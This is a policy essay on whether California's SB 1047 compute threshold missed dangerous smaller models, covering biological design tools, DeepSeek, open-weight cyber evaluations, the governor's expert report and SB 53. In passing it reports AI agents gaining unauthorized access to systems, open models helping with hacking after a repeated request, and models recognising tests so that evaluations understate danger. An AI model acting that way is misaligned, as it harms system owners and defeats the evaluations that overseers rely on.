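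Many of these tools don't need safeguards. Halstead thinks most biological tools pose limited risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the largest general models, sets aside many defensive and analytic tools, such as those for quality control, in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). A rule that put duties on all 1,196 models to catch a few dozen would be far too broad.

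### Who could use them

To do harm with a molecule or organism that a model proposes, someone has to make it, test whether it behaves as predicted, and then produce and release it. These steps take skill, materials and laboratories, which the model does not supply. Biological tools are also hard to use. Halstead thought scientific novices were unlikely to succeed with them because they would need to know both biology and programming.

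The people who can use such tools are therefore mostly people who could already do some harm without them. Halstead notes that thousands of people can make viruses from scratch without AI. He worries that biological tools could help the most skilled people develop a pathogen worse than any that exists. With chatbots, the worry is that many more people might manage to produce a known pathogen. Because of the first risk, he suggests that biological tools "may pose greater risks" than chatbots, which is close to Newsom's wording.

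Whether the specialist tool is more dangerous then depends on how many skilled people want to cause a mass-casualty attack and how much the tool would add to what they can already do. Nobody knows either quantity well. If almost no skilled people want to cause such an attack, the chatbot is the bigger problem even though its worst case is milder. If the main concern is a government with a secret weapons program, the specialist tool matters more, though a California law would hardly restrain that government. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a Risk Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Biological Design* (2026), RAND researchers now rate the severity of a biological change and the skill needed to achieve it on separate scales.

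Von Csefalvay's objection is weaker in biology than in chemistry. Known poisons are already lethal, so a new one adds little. But a new pathogen could spread further than any known one, and a design for such a pathogen would matter even if thousands of people can already make the known ones.

General models could let more people use specialist tools. Halstead described a system that would take a request in plain language, choose and run the right biological tool, and explain the result. He judged that such systems could not yet give a novice these abilities. By July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was treating AI agents that operate biological tools as a risk in their own right. NTI, a nonprofit security organization, reported "steady, incremental progress" in the tools themselves that spring, including better protein design.

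If the danger to the public comes mainly from combining a specialist tool with a general model, rules for the largest general models would also reduce the danger from small specialist ones. The developer of the general model is much better placed to prevent harm than a university group that published its code two years ago, because the developer usually runs the model on its own servers and can refuse a request or cut off a user. The rules would not have this effect if a smaller general model could do the same job, which is the other version of Newsom's objection.

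### What SB 1047 would have reached

SB 1047 would not have covered any of the models in the table. Evo 2 comes closest, and its larger version used about a forty-fifth of the necessary compute. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier for a 10^26 run, training it would have cost about $3 million. Epoch AI's estimate for a run of 10^24 operations is higher, in the high millions of dollars, but still far below the bill's $100 million floor. Cutting the compute threshold to 10^23 would therefore not have covered Evo 2 on its own.

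The bill would have addressed a small part of the problem. A developer assessing a covered model for critical harms would have had to consider whether it could help someone use a biological tool to make a weapon. The whistleblower rule also extended to models below the threshold, so it might have mattered at Meta, which built both ESM2-15B and much larger language models.

Lowering the threshold would have been an awkward fix, even without the cost floor. Universities produce most of the publicly documented biological models, and many would have struggled with annual audits. Biological models are also harder to test before release. Testers usually check whether a chatbot will reveal something that experts already know. Halstead points out that testing a biological tool could mean creating dangerous knowledge that nobody had before, and that confirming the result might require hazardous laboratory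 work.

He preferred two other measures, neither of which needs a compute threshold. Governments would regularly review the published literature for signs of dangerous abilities, which is safer because it produces nothing new, and would require companies that make DNA to order to screen those orders. Later proposals don't need a threshold either. NTI wants developers to grant access to biological tools in tiers, according to the risk and the user's legitimacy. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine measures from a RAND report that August, including protecting biological tools and data sets and controlling access to the materials for a weapon.

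On this first meaning, Newsom was right that the bill left a gap. Specialists rate the abilities of some models trained with a small fraction of SB 1047's compute as a high concern, and the bill would not have covered any of them. These models are plausibly as dangerous as the largest general models in the hands of skilled users, but this is unproven for everyone else. The evidence also supports his suspicion that size is a poor guide to danger in this field, and it is stronger now than it was in 2024. But California could have adopted measures suited to these tools alongside SB 1047, and Newsom proposed neither DNA screening nor any other rule for biological models in his veto message.

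## Smaller general models that approach the largest ones

Newsom's sentence could also refer to general models that match the largest ones with far less training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to provide an example less than four months after the veto. It released V3, a general language model, in December 2024, and R1, a version of V3 with extra training in reasoning, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored about as well on published benchmarks as OpenAI's o1, the model Dean Ball had used to show the weakness of SB 1047's threshold.

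### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek published enough detail for outsiders to estimate its models' training compute. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^24 operations. The extra training for R1 brought the total to roughly 4 × 10^24. V3 used about 3 percent of SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, and R1 about 4 percent. Epoch AI estimated that V3 cost about $5 million to train and R1 another $1 million, compared with the bill's $100 million threshold.

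SB 1047 would have required nothing of DeepSeek for either model, which is why people who doubted compute thresholds found the case persuasive. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, Ball (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek had publicly matched o1 before Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta did, and described the episode as exposing "real weaknesses" in American AI policy.

But R1 did not match a model above the threshold, because no known model was above it. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25 operations, ten times R1's total but less than half the threshold. DeepSeek compared the two models on 11 benchmarks of its own choosing, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, since developers tend to publish scores that favor their own models.

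A fairer test became possible in July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, which probably did exceed the bill's compute threshold. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model (developer, release) | Estimated training compute | Share of 10^26 | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 5 × 10^26, speculative | 500 percent | 147 |
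| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, July 2025) | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5 percent | 146 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 66 percent | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6 percent | 148 |

An Alibaba model scored within two points of Grok 4 in the same month, using about a hundredth of the compute. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the comparison probably overstates Alibaba's efficiency, and the margins of error are several points wide. Even so, this result is much better evidence for Newsom's objection than R1 was.

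The GPT-5 estimate points to a problem Newsom did not mention. If it is right, the best-known AI company's flagship model was also below the threshold, and SB 1047 would not have covered a leading model from the kind of developer it was written for.

### Four ways to need less training compute

Better algorithms and data let a model learn more from each training operation. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts," a network divided into sections, of which only a few work on any given token. If all 671 billion parameters had worked on every token, the same training data would have required about 6 × 10^25 operations, 18 times as many as V3 used. V3 also stores less information about earlier parts of a text as it processes the rest. It clearly outperforms Meta's Llama 3 70B, which lacks many of these techniques and took about twice as much compute to train. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic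 Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) counts 36 innovations in the main training stage of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

Such techniques spread quickly between large and small developers, through published papers and researchers who change jobs. A company with ten times the compute can therefore adopt DeepSeek's methods and keep most of its lead.

**Distillation.** DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on answers that R1 had written. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the results on a high-school mathematics competition (AIME) and on a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

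| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The method needs only about 4 billion tokens of data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that works out to under 10^21 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the legal threshold. The method starts from an already trained Qwen model, but training that model also took far fewer operations than the threshold.

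The table also shows where distillation fails. The smallest model did only slightly better on GPQA than random guessing among four options. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can cut compute severalfold across a broad range of skills, though probably not tenfold, and by much more for a single narrow skill. The larger savings for narrow skills matter for this objection because someone planning an attack needs only one skill.

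Developers of the strongest models can also make distillation harder by limiting who can use those models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models.

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with reinforcement learning after the main training run. In this method, the model attempts a question many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Epoch AI estimated the scale from DeepSeek's papers as about 8,000 rounds, with 1,024 questions per round, 64 attempts at each question and about 4,000 tokens per attempt. That comes to about 2 trillion tokens and 6 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of the operations in V3's main run. The number of questions per round is a guess based on DeepSeek's earlier work, so the total could easily be half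 as large.

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used about a fiftieth of SB 1047's compute limit for fine-tuning. It worked well because V3 was already strong. A weak model rarely answers a hard question correctly, so the developer has few good attempts to reward.

A smaller model can make up part of the difference with a larger one by using more computation at the time of use. It can work longer on each question, as o1 does, or attempt a task repeatedly until it succeeds. The user pays for the extra computation on each question.

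The owner of a larger model can also use extra computation when running it, though. Arnold and Bernardo accept that heavy use of this technique could make a training threshold miss some models, but they add that when two models use equal computation on a question, the one with more training compute tends to do better. Extra computation therefore improves a small model's performance without necessarily changing which model is ahead.

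### How quickly 10^26 becomes less

Researchers summarize most of these gains as a yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given level of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start from a simple equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. The constant k measures how much a given increase in compute raises the score. Comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had built with the same methods gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models that were not distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. For the score to stay the same, ln(F) must then fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77 a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about six each year.

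The result depends heavily on k. One generation of Llama models gives a yearly factor of 4, and another gives 20. With statistical error included, the factor ranges from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

Other estimates disagree just as widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives the standard earlier figure as threefold a year, which covers only the main training run and the years 2012 to 2023. Its own analysis of newer models, which includes later training, found 16- to 60-fold a year. MIRI expects about 20-fold for the coming year, with a range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. At the slow end, Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a doubling of efficiency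 every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Suppose that a developer had trained a model with exactly 10^26 operations in 2024. This is how much compute would match its general performance later:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Reason Foundation) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold (the earlier standard figure) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
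| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 20-fold (MIRI) | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, a 2026 model could match the 2024 model with a ninth of the compute. If it falls sixfold a year, the 2026 model would need a thirty-sixth, slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, the matching run would cost about $8 million in the first case and $2 million in the second, before any fall in chip prices. Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations would cover the 2026 model in the first case but not in the second.

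Every estimate in the table implies that some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations will soon equal the 2024 model that this fixed threshold was chosen to catch. The estimates differ on whether building such a model will take a well-funded start-up or a small team.

There are reasons to favor the slower rows for small developers. Epoch AI notes that a tenfold yearly gain would imply a million-fold improvement between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, although the two designs are fairly similar. Better training data probably explains much of the gain. Some of the rest may come from techniques that help more as the training run grows. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the modern network design, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer with little compute would get less from such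 techniques than the industry average suggests. But these experiments were tiny compared with real training runs, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds near 10^26 operations.

Some developers also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes the followers look closer than they are.

### How many months behind

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. This was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the gap had widened slightly from the three months the organization measured in October 2025.

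This compares open models with closed ones rather than small with large, but it is still a rough guide, because the open-weight models for which Epoch AI has recent estimates were trained with around 4 to 6 × 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the legal threshold. Their developers are not small by ordinary standards. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before going public, used most of their research computing for work other than final training runs, such as experiments. A university group could not reproduce their results by paying for the final run alone.

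A four-month lag is shorter than the compute gap alone would predict. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and both increase their compute fourfold and improve their methods threefold each year, the follower would reach the leader's level about 11 months late. If methods improved sixfold a year, the lag would be about 9 months. The shorter measured lag suggests that distillation and copying are helping followers substantially, or that the benchmarks overstate their abilities.

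*How far behind are open models* compares scores on public benchmarks with scores on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. It finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on the private benchmarks, which would put open models about eight months behind.

For this objection, tests of dangerous skills matter more than general scores. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models on hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test:

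- In 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.
- In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11.

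The gap of four to seven months was narrower than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. AISI regards the simulated attacks as the weaker evidence because they are few and lack the active defenders of a real network. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

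Later measurements do not show the gap closing further. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

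### As dangerous later, or more dangerous now

Newsom compared smaller models with "the models targeted by SB 1047" but did not say when they might become equally or more dangerous. Smaller general models have since caught up with the large models of 2024, so he was right if that is what he meant. If he meant that a smaller general model would be more dangerous than the largest ones of its own time, the evidence so far is against him.

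AISI has tested models for hacking ability since 2023, and a closed model has led its tests throughout. In April 2026 it saw some of its largest jumps yet, in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks in full. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that the 2026 cases of unauthorized access by AI agents included OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

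The four routes help to explain this order. Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from. Copying also leaves a company behind, because even if it understood a rival's new method on the day of release, it would need a few months to train a model with it, and the rival would move on during that time. Only new algorithms could put a developer with little compute ahead. Epoch AI doubts that such developers will find them faster than richer ones, who can run more experiments, but does not rule it out.

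The leading models come from the largest developers, but that does not prove they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, and its estimate for GPT-5 was below 10^26. The order in which the models arrived therefore supports a law on the leading developers better than any particular compute threshold.

A model released later can still do more harm if its developer publishes the weights and so can no longer block requests or ban users. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when testers asked again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The open models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

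When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the corrected code becomes public before most users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai used about 4.4 × 10^24 operations to train an earlier model, GLM-4.7, and would have had to use more than twenty times as many for GLM-5.3 to exceed the bill's computing threshold. Stronger closed models already existed, but anyone could download GLM-5.3.

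This is the best argument for Newsom's sentence as it applies to general models, and it depends more on open weights than on size. It was an awkward argument for him to make, given his worry about open source. Extending SB 1047 to smaller models might not have helped much, because most of the open-weight models discussed here come from Chinese companies, over which California has limited power.

The delay also makes a law on the largest models somewhat useful as an early warning. If a leading developer has to test its model and finds that it can break into well-defended networks, others can expect to download a model with that ability some months later. AISI calls this interval "preparation time" for people who defend computer systems, and a hospital or software company can fix many flaws in four to seven months.

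SB 1047 took almost seven months to pass after its introduction, and the agency it would have empowered was to update the compute threshold only once a year. An open-weight model could have gained a newly discovered dangerous capability before the agency's next update, so a warning about that capability would have been more useful to people who can patch software than to the officials who set the threshold.

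## The governor's expert report on thresholds, 2025

The study that Newsom commissioned on the day of the veto came out in June 2025, almost five months after DeepSeek released R1, so its writers had seen how close a cheaper model could come to OpenAI's best. One chapter addresses how a law should decide which AI developers it covers, the question Newsom had raised about SB 1047.

### The group and its assignment

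Three people led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads UC Berkeley's computing college; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, who had criticized 10^26 as an arbitrary number.

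Newsom's office had promised a "trajectory analysis" of frontier models. In December 2024, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models described a more modest plan to review recent research, publish a draft for comment and finish by the summer. The group mentioned no new experiments.

The group released its draft on 18 March 2025. The California Governor's Office presented it as the product of an "empirical, science-based analysis" in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025). CalMatters reported that the draft was earning praise and that it recommended that lawmakers make AI companies be more open about how they build and run their models. The draft drew more than 60 comments, at least a quarter each from universities, business and nonprofit groups.

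Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. They declined to argue for or against any particular bill. They favored requiring developers to publish more about their models, protecting whistleblowers and independent testers, and setting up a government system to collect reports of harm after release. The chapter on scope covers which developers these rules should apply to.

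### Four kinds of threshold

American law sets thresholds on many things besides compute. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets, for instance, face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. The group sorted possible thresholds for AI into four kinds and found a precedent for each.

| Threshold on | Example for AI | Precedent in another field | When the figure is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| the developer | number of employees | firms with 10 or fewer workers keep fewer injury records | before training |
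| cost | training compute | plants that can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | before training, as an estimate |
| the model | score on finding software flaws | children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | after training |
| downstream impact | number of commercial users | the EU puts extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users | after release |

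The last column reflects the first of three practical tests that the group proposed for comparing thresholds. Timing matters because a law can't require care in choosing training data if a developer learns only after release that the law covers its model. SB 1047 imposed duties before training, so it needed a figure that was available by then.

The second criterion is how easily people can measure the quantity and agree on the method. Compute does well on this criterion, but tests of a model's abilities do badly because researchers have not settled which ones to trust.

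The third test is that outsiders should be able to check the figure. The group pointed to an earlier AI rule in New York that let each company decide whether the rule applied to it, and compliance was poor. Other researchers can repeat a test of a model's abilities, but checking its training compute may require monitoring the chips the developer used, and outsiders may have no way to check the size of its training data.

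No kind of threshold comfortably meets all three criteria. The group advised starting from the purpose of the law and considering these practical criteria afterward. A law meant to shelter start-ups could exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. One meant to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities could sort models by their results on tests of those abilities.

SB 1047 was mainly the latter kind of law, so by this advice its drafters should have looked first at capability tests. Wiener's February draft moved partly in that direction with its clause on general performance.

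### What the group concluded about each kind

The group considered thresholds based on a developer's size generally undesirable for AI. DeepSeek had shown that a small organization could build an influential and possibly risky model, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may count as small by head count. A size threshold could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. The group's concern was with customary measures that ignore how the AI industry works. That concern is relevant to the revenue test in SB 53, though the law combines revenue with compute.

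The group viewed compute thresholds more favorably but wrote that lawmakers should not use them alone. Besides the familiar problems of falling compute needs and distillation, it noted that models for text, images and other kinds of data take vastly different amounts of compute, and that training compute does not measure how widely people use a model. It also expected difficulty counting the compute used to make synthetic data, which is training material that other models have generated. The group concluded that if legislators use compute thresholds "at all," the thresholds may work best as an easily applied first filter, as Heim and Koessler had also argued.

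Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that training compute may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers. But the group had compared compute only with other measures of cost, such as the size of the data set or the money spent. It judged these harder to compare between developers, which counts against SB 1047's $100 million floor. The group's summary of the bill mentions this floor but leaves out the 10^26 operations that a covered model also had to exceed, so anyone relying on the summary would misunderstand what Newsom had vetoed.

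Tests of risk and measures of impact seemed more promising to the group for safety law because they are closer to the harm legislators want to prevent, but neither was ready. Developers of open-weight models often don't know who uses them, so the group suggested elsewhere that websites hosting such models could publish download counts.

The group also wanted lawmakers to be able to replace a metric as well as change its value. It cited the EU's AI Act as an example. European regulators start from 10^25 operations but may also consider a model's benchmark results, its energy use or whether it has 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert them to a risky model that meets no numerical threshold.

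### Comments from the Institute for Law & AI

According to the group, everyone who raised compute thresholds in public comments on this chapter acknowledged that these thresholds have serious flaws. Some still thought them useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly. In the final version, the group sharpened its criticism of relying on compute alone and added passages on distillation and more efficient training methods.

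Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two staff members of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, were among those who defended compute. In *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, they called it the best single threshold currently available, provided that a law pairs it with other criteria, especially capability tests, which track risk more closely and should stay useful longer.

They mainly asked for a stronger statement on updating. They wrote that legislators resist giving an agency power to change a law's scope because companies fear surprises, politicians fear overreach, and state agencies may lack the expertise. They proposed regular reviews on a fixed timetable, a competent and well-funded updater, and a purpose clause to limit what the updater may do. Their sample clause would allow extensions only to models that are the most advanced "in at least one domain" or that substantially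 raise the risk of a named harm. Under this wording, an agency could cover a leading protein-design model, however little compute its developer had used, without covering thousands of ordinary small models.

Arnold and Bernardo supported their request by stating, incorrectly, that the final draft of SB 1047 had no way of updating its scope except an adjustment for inflation. That adjustment applied to the $100 million floor, but a state agency was to revise the compute thresholds every year. The mistake doesn't weaken the general case for updating, but it suggests that even careful readers remembered little of the provision that best answered the charge that the bill was rigid.

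They also suggested ways to narrow a law without moving its threshold. A law could exempt small businesses, require reports but not full evaluations from smaller developers, or lift the requirements on a model after months of use without trouble. They offered four more tests for comparing thresholds: how closely a measure tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is, and how well it adapts. On evasion, they thought developers could do the paperwork once for a family of similar models, but that rules against particular dangers might have to cover distilled copies too.

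The final chapter still lists only the original three tests and does not discuss purpose clauses. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, also asked for protection for employees who disclose a danger to the public when nobody has broken a law or a company policy. The final version also leans toward such protection. This matters especially for smaller models, because a developer with no duties under a safety law can't violate it, so a rule that covers only reports of lawbreaking wouldn't protect an employee who reported a dangerous small model.

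### Why a first filter doesn't catch small models

Both the group and the Institute's staff recommended using compute as a filter, then examining the models above the threshold more closely. This helps when a law covers too many models. For example, if ten models exceed 10^26 operations and tests show that seven are harmless, the regulator can excuse those seven.

A dangerous model below the compute threshold never reaches the second stage, so the DNA model Evo 2 would go unexamined however good the tests were. To catch a model like that, a law needs to cover models that exceed the compute threshold *or* meet some other condition. Wiener's early drafts had such an alternative, though only for general performance.

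The EU's scientific panel is one way to examine small models, because a few experts can monitor the field without every university laboratory having to file reports. But the EU's rule applies to general-purpose models, so a specialist tool like Evo 2 would probably not be covered. Bommasani and colleagues praised the European arrangement as flexible but did not say that their preferred use of compute leaves this gap open.

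### The report measured against the veto message

The group partly provided the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom had demanded. To describe the state of the technology, it relied heavily on the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts led by Bengio. Citing that survey, the group reported that experts disagree on whether AI will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that there is some evidence for each view.

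The group added a section on what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. There were also signs that models can often tell when they are being tested, so tests may understate the danger. Several of these findings came from the companies' own reports on their leading models, the kind SB 1047 was written for. The findings are evidence of a trend, but none of them links a given amount of compute to a given level of danger, so they don't give legislators a better threshold than 10^26.

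The group also took a broader view of evidence than Newsom, who had stressed known and demonstrable risks. Bommasani and colleagues accepted predictions, simulations and historical comparisons, and noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. By that standard, Wiener's argument for testing models larger than any yet examined deserved more credit than Newsom gave it.

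The group gave Newsom some support on smaller models, but did not adopt his statement that they could be more dangerous. It defined frontier models as the most capable foundation models, with no minimum amount of compute, whereas SB 53 later defined the term by a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its examples from March 2025 included R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has only 32 billion parameters. The group, which Newsom had chosen, therefore counted at least one model that SB 1047 would not have covered, R1, among the leading models. This fits the reading that he meant general models that catch up.

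The scoping chapter doesn't discuss specialist tools such as protein-design models, because the assignment concerned frontier models. Its closest remark is that different kinds of data take different amounts of compute. Arnold and Bernardo mentioned specialist models only briefly, writing that compute tracks advanced capabilities well, with "some exceptions amongst specialized models."

The group responded in a similar way to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored where a system is used. It agreed that context matters and suggested thresholds that reflect the type of use, such as hiring, housing or criminal justice. But when commenters asked for rules on particular uses, it listed the subject among those outside its scope. The study Newsom commissioned therefore left most of the question of high-risk settings to others, although Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, had made it a main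 reason for rejecting the bill.

The report strengthens the governor's objection to compute as a criticism of the bill but weakens it as a reason for the veto. The group agreed with him that compute is a poor measure of risk and that the law must keep pace with the technology, and SB 1047 gave its agency no power to replace compute with another metric. But the group also called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary," and its scoping chapter never suggested that an imperfect threshold is worse than none. The group's recommended use of compute is close to SB 1047's requirement that developers above the threshold test their models. The bill also used that threshold to impose audits and shutdown requirements regardless of the test results, and the group's preference for proportionate duties supports the governor on that point.

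The recommendation most useful for small models is a reporting system that does not depend on compute. Developers would have to report certain harms and users could report them voluntarily, so officials might hear about a dangerous model that no threshold had covered. The group advised starting with a narrow list of harms to keep the reports manageable. Officials would learn from accidents and near misses, so the system is much better suited to a faulty medical tool than to a new pathogen.

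## How SB 53 kept 10^26 operations and added a revenue test

Senator Wiener rewrote his next AI bill, SB 53, on 8 July 2025, three weeks after the governor's working group published its final report. He kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but used it to identify developers instead of models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, a "large developer" was anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer's duties covered all of its foundation models, including small ones.

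Under the July text, a large developer had to publish a safety and security protocol describing how it tested for catastrophic risks and reduced them. It could leave out models that posed no material catastrophic risk, but it had to explain how it decided which ones to leave out. A company that trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and a distilled model with a hundredth of that would have had to account for both, whereas SB 1047 would not have covered the smaller one. The July text addressed only part of Newsom's objection, because a developer that had never trained a large model had no duties under it.

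One reason the bill's findings gave for the threshold was that it captured "only highly resourced developers" spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Wiener was therefore using compute to indicate a developer's wealth as well as a model's abilities.

From 2027, the Attorney General could have revised the definition of a large developer every year by regulation and replaced compute with another measure. The new definition still had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General concluded that poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required the Attorney General to report promptly to the Legislature and propose a way to deal with it. Only the Legislature could then extend the law to them. This provision would have made the Attorney General responsible for responding if the danger Newsom described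 from smaller models appeared.

### The committee adds a revenue condition

At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to amendments that limited the term "large developer" to companies with more than $100 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Staff cited the working group's conclusion that training compute works best as a first filter, if legislators use it at all. They took the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier, and wrote that the change would spare smaller start-ups undue burdens.

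The revenue test doesn't fit the criticism very well, since a company's revenue doesn't show what its model can do. The group had also cautioned against customary thresholds based on a developer's size, but staff did not mention this warning when they explained the amendment.

The revenue condition makes more sense as a way to protect start-ups. A young company with almost no sales can raise $200 million from investors and spend it on one training run. As computing gets cheaper, 10^26 operations also becomes a weaker sign of wealth. The committee removed the finding about highly resourced developers when it added the revenue condition, and the enacted law has no such finding.

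The same amendments made the bill stricter in other ways, adding yearly independent audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death or catastrophe. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0.

A coalition of opponents led by the California Chamber of Commerce quoted Newsom's sentence about smaller, specialized models and warned that SB 53, too, would probably fail to address them. But the coalition also objected to making developers justify leaving models out of their protocols, the rule that brought a large developer's small models into the bill. It wanted a bill that would not "capture all big foundational models," a change that would have reduced coverage of large models without adding small ones.

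The Chamber of Progress, which had called the harms in SB 1047 imaginary, warned that SB 53 might miss small models with "significant real-world risks." It blamed a $100 million compute-cost threshold, but the July text had no such threshold.

### What the September amendments removed

Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September. The staff analysis for a hearing six days later, also titled Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes since July and explains that he made them "to address opposition concerns." Four of them changed which developers and models the bill covered, or who could revise its scope:

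- The revenue condition for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Foundation models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer dropped out of the safety and reporting duties.
- Developers above 10^26 operations but below the revenue condition received a short list of duties.
- The Attorney General lost the power to revise the definition, and the Department of Technology would instead advise the Legislature every year.

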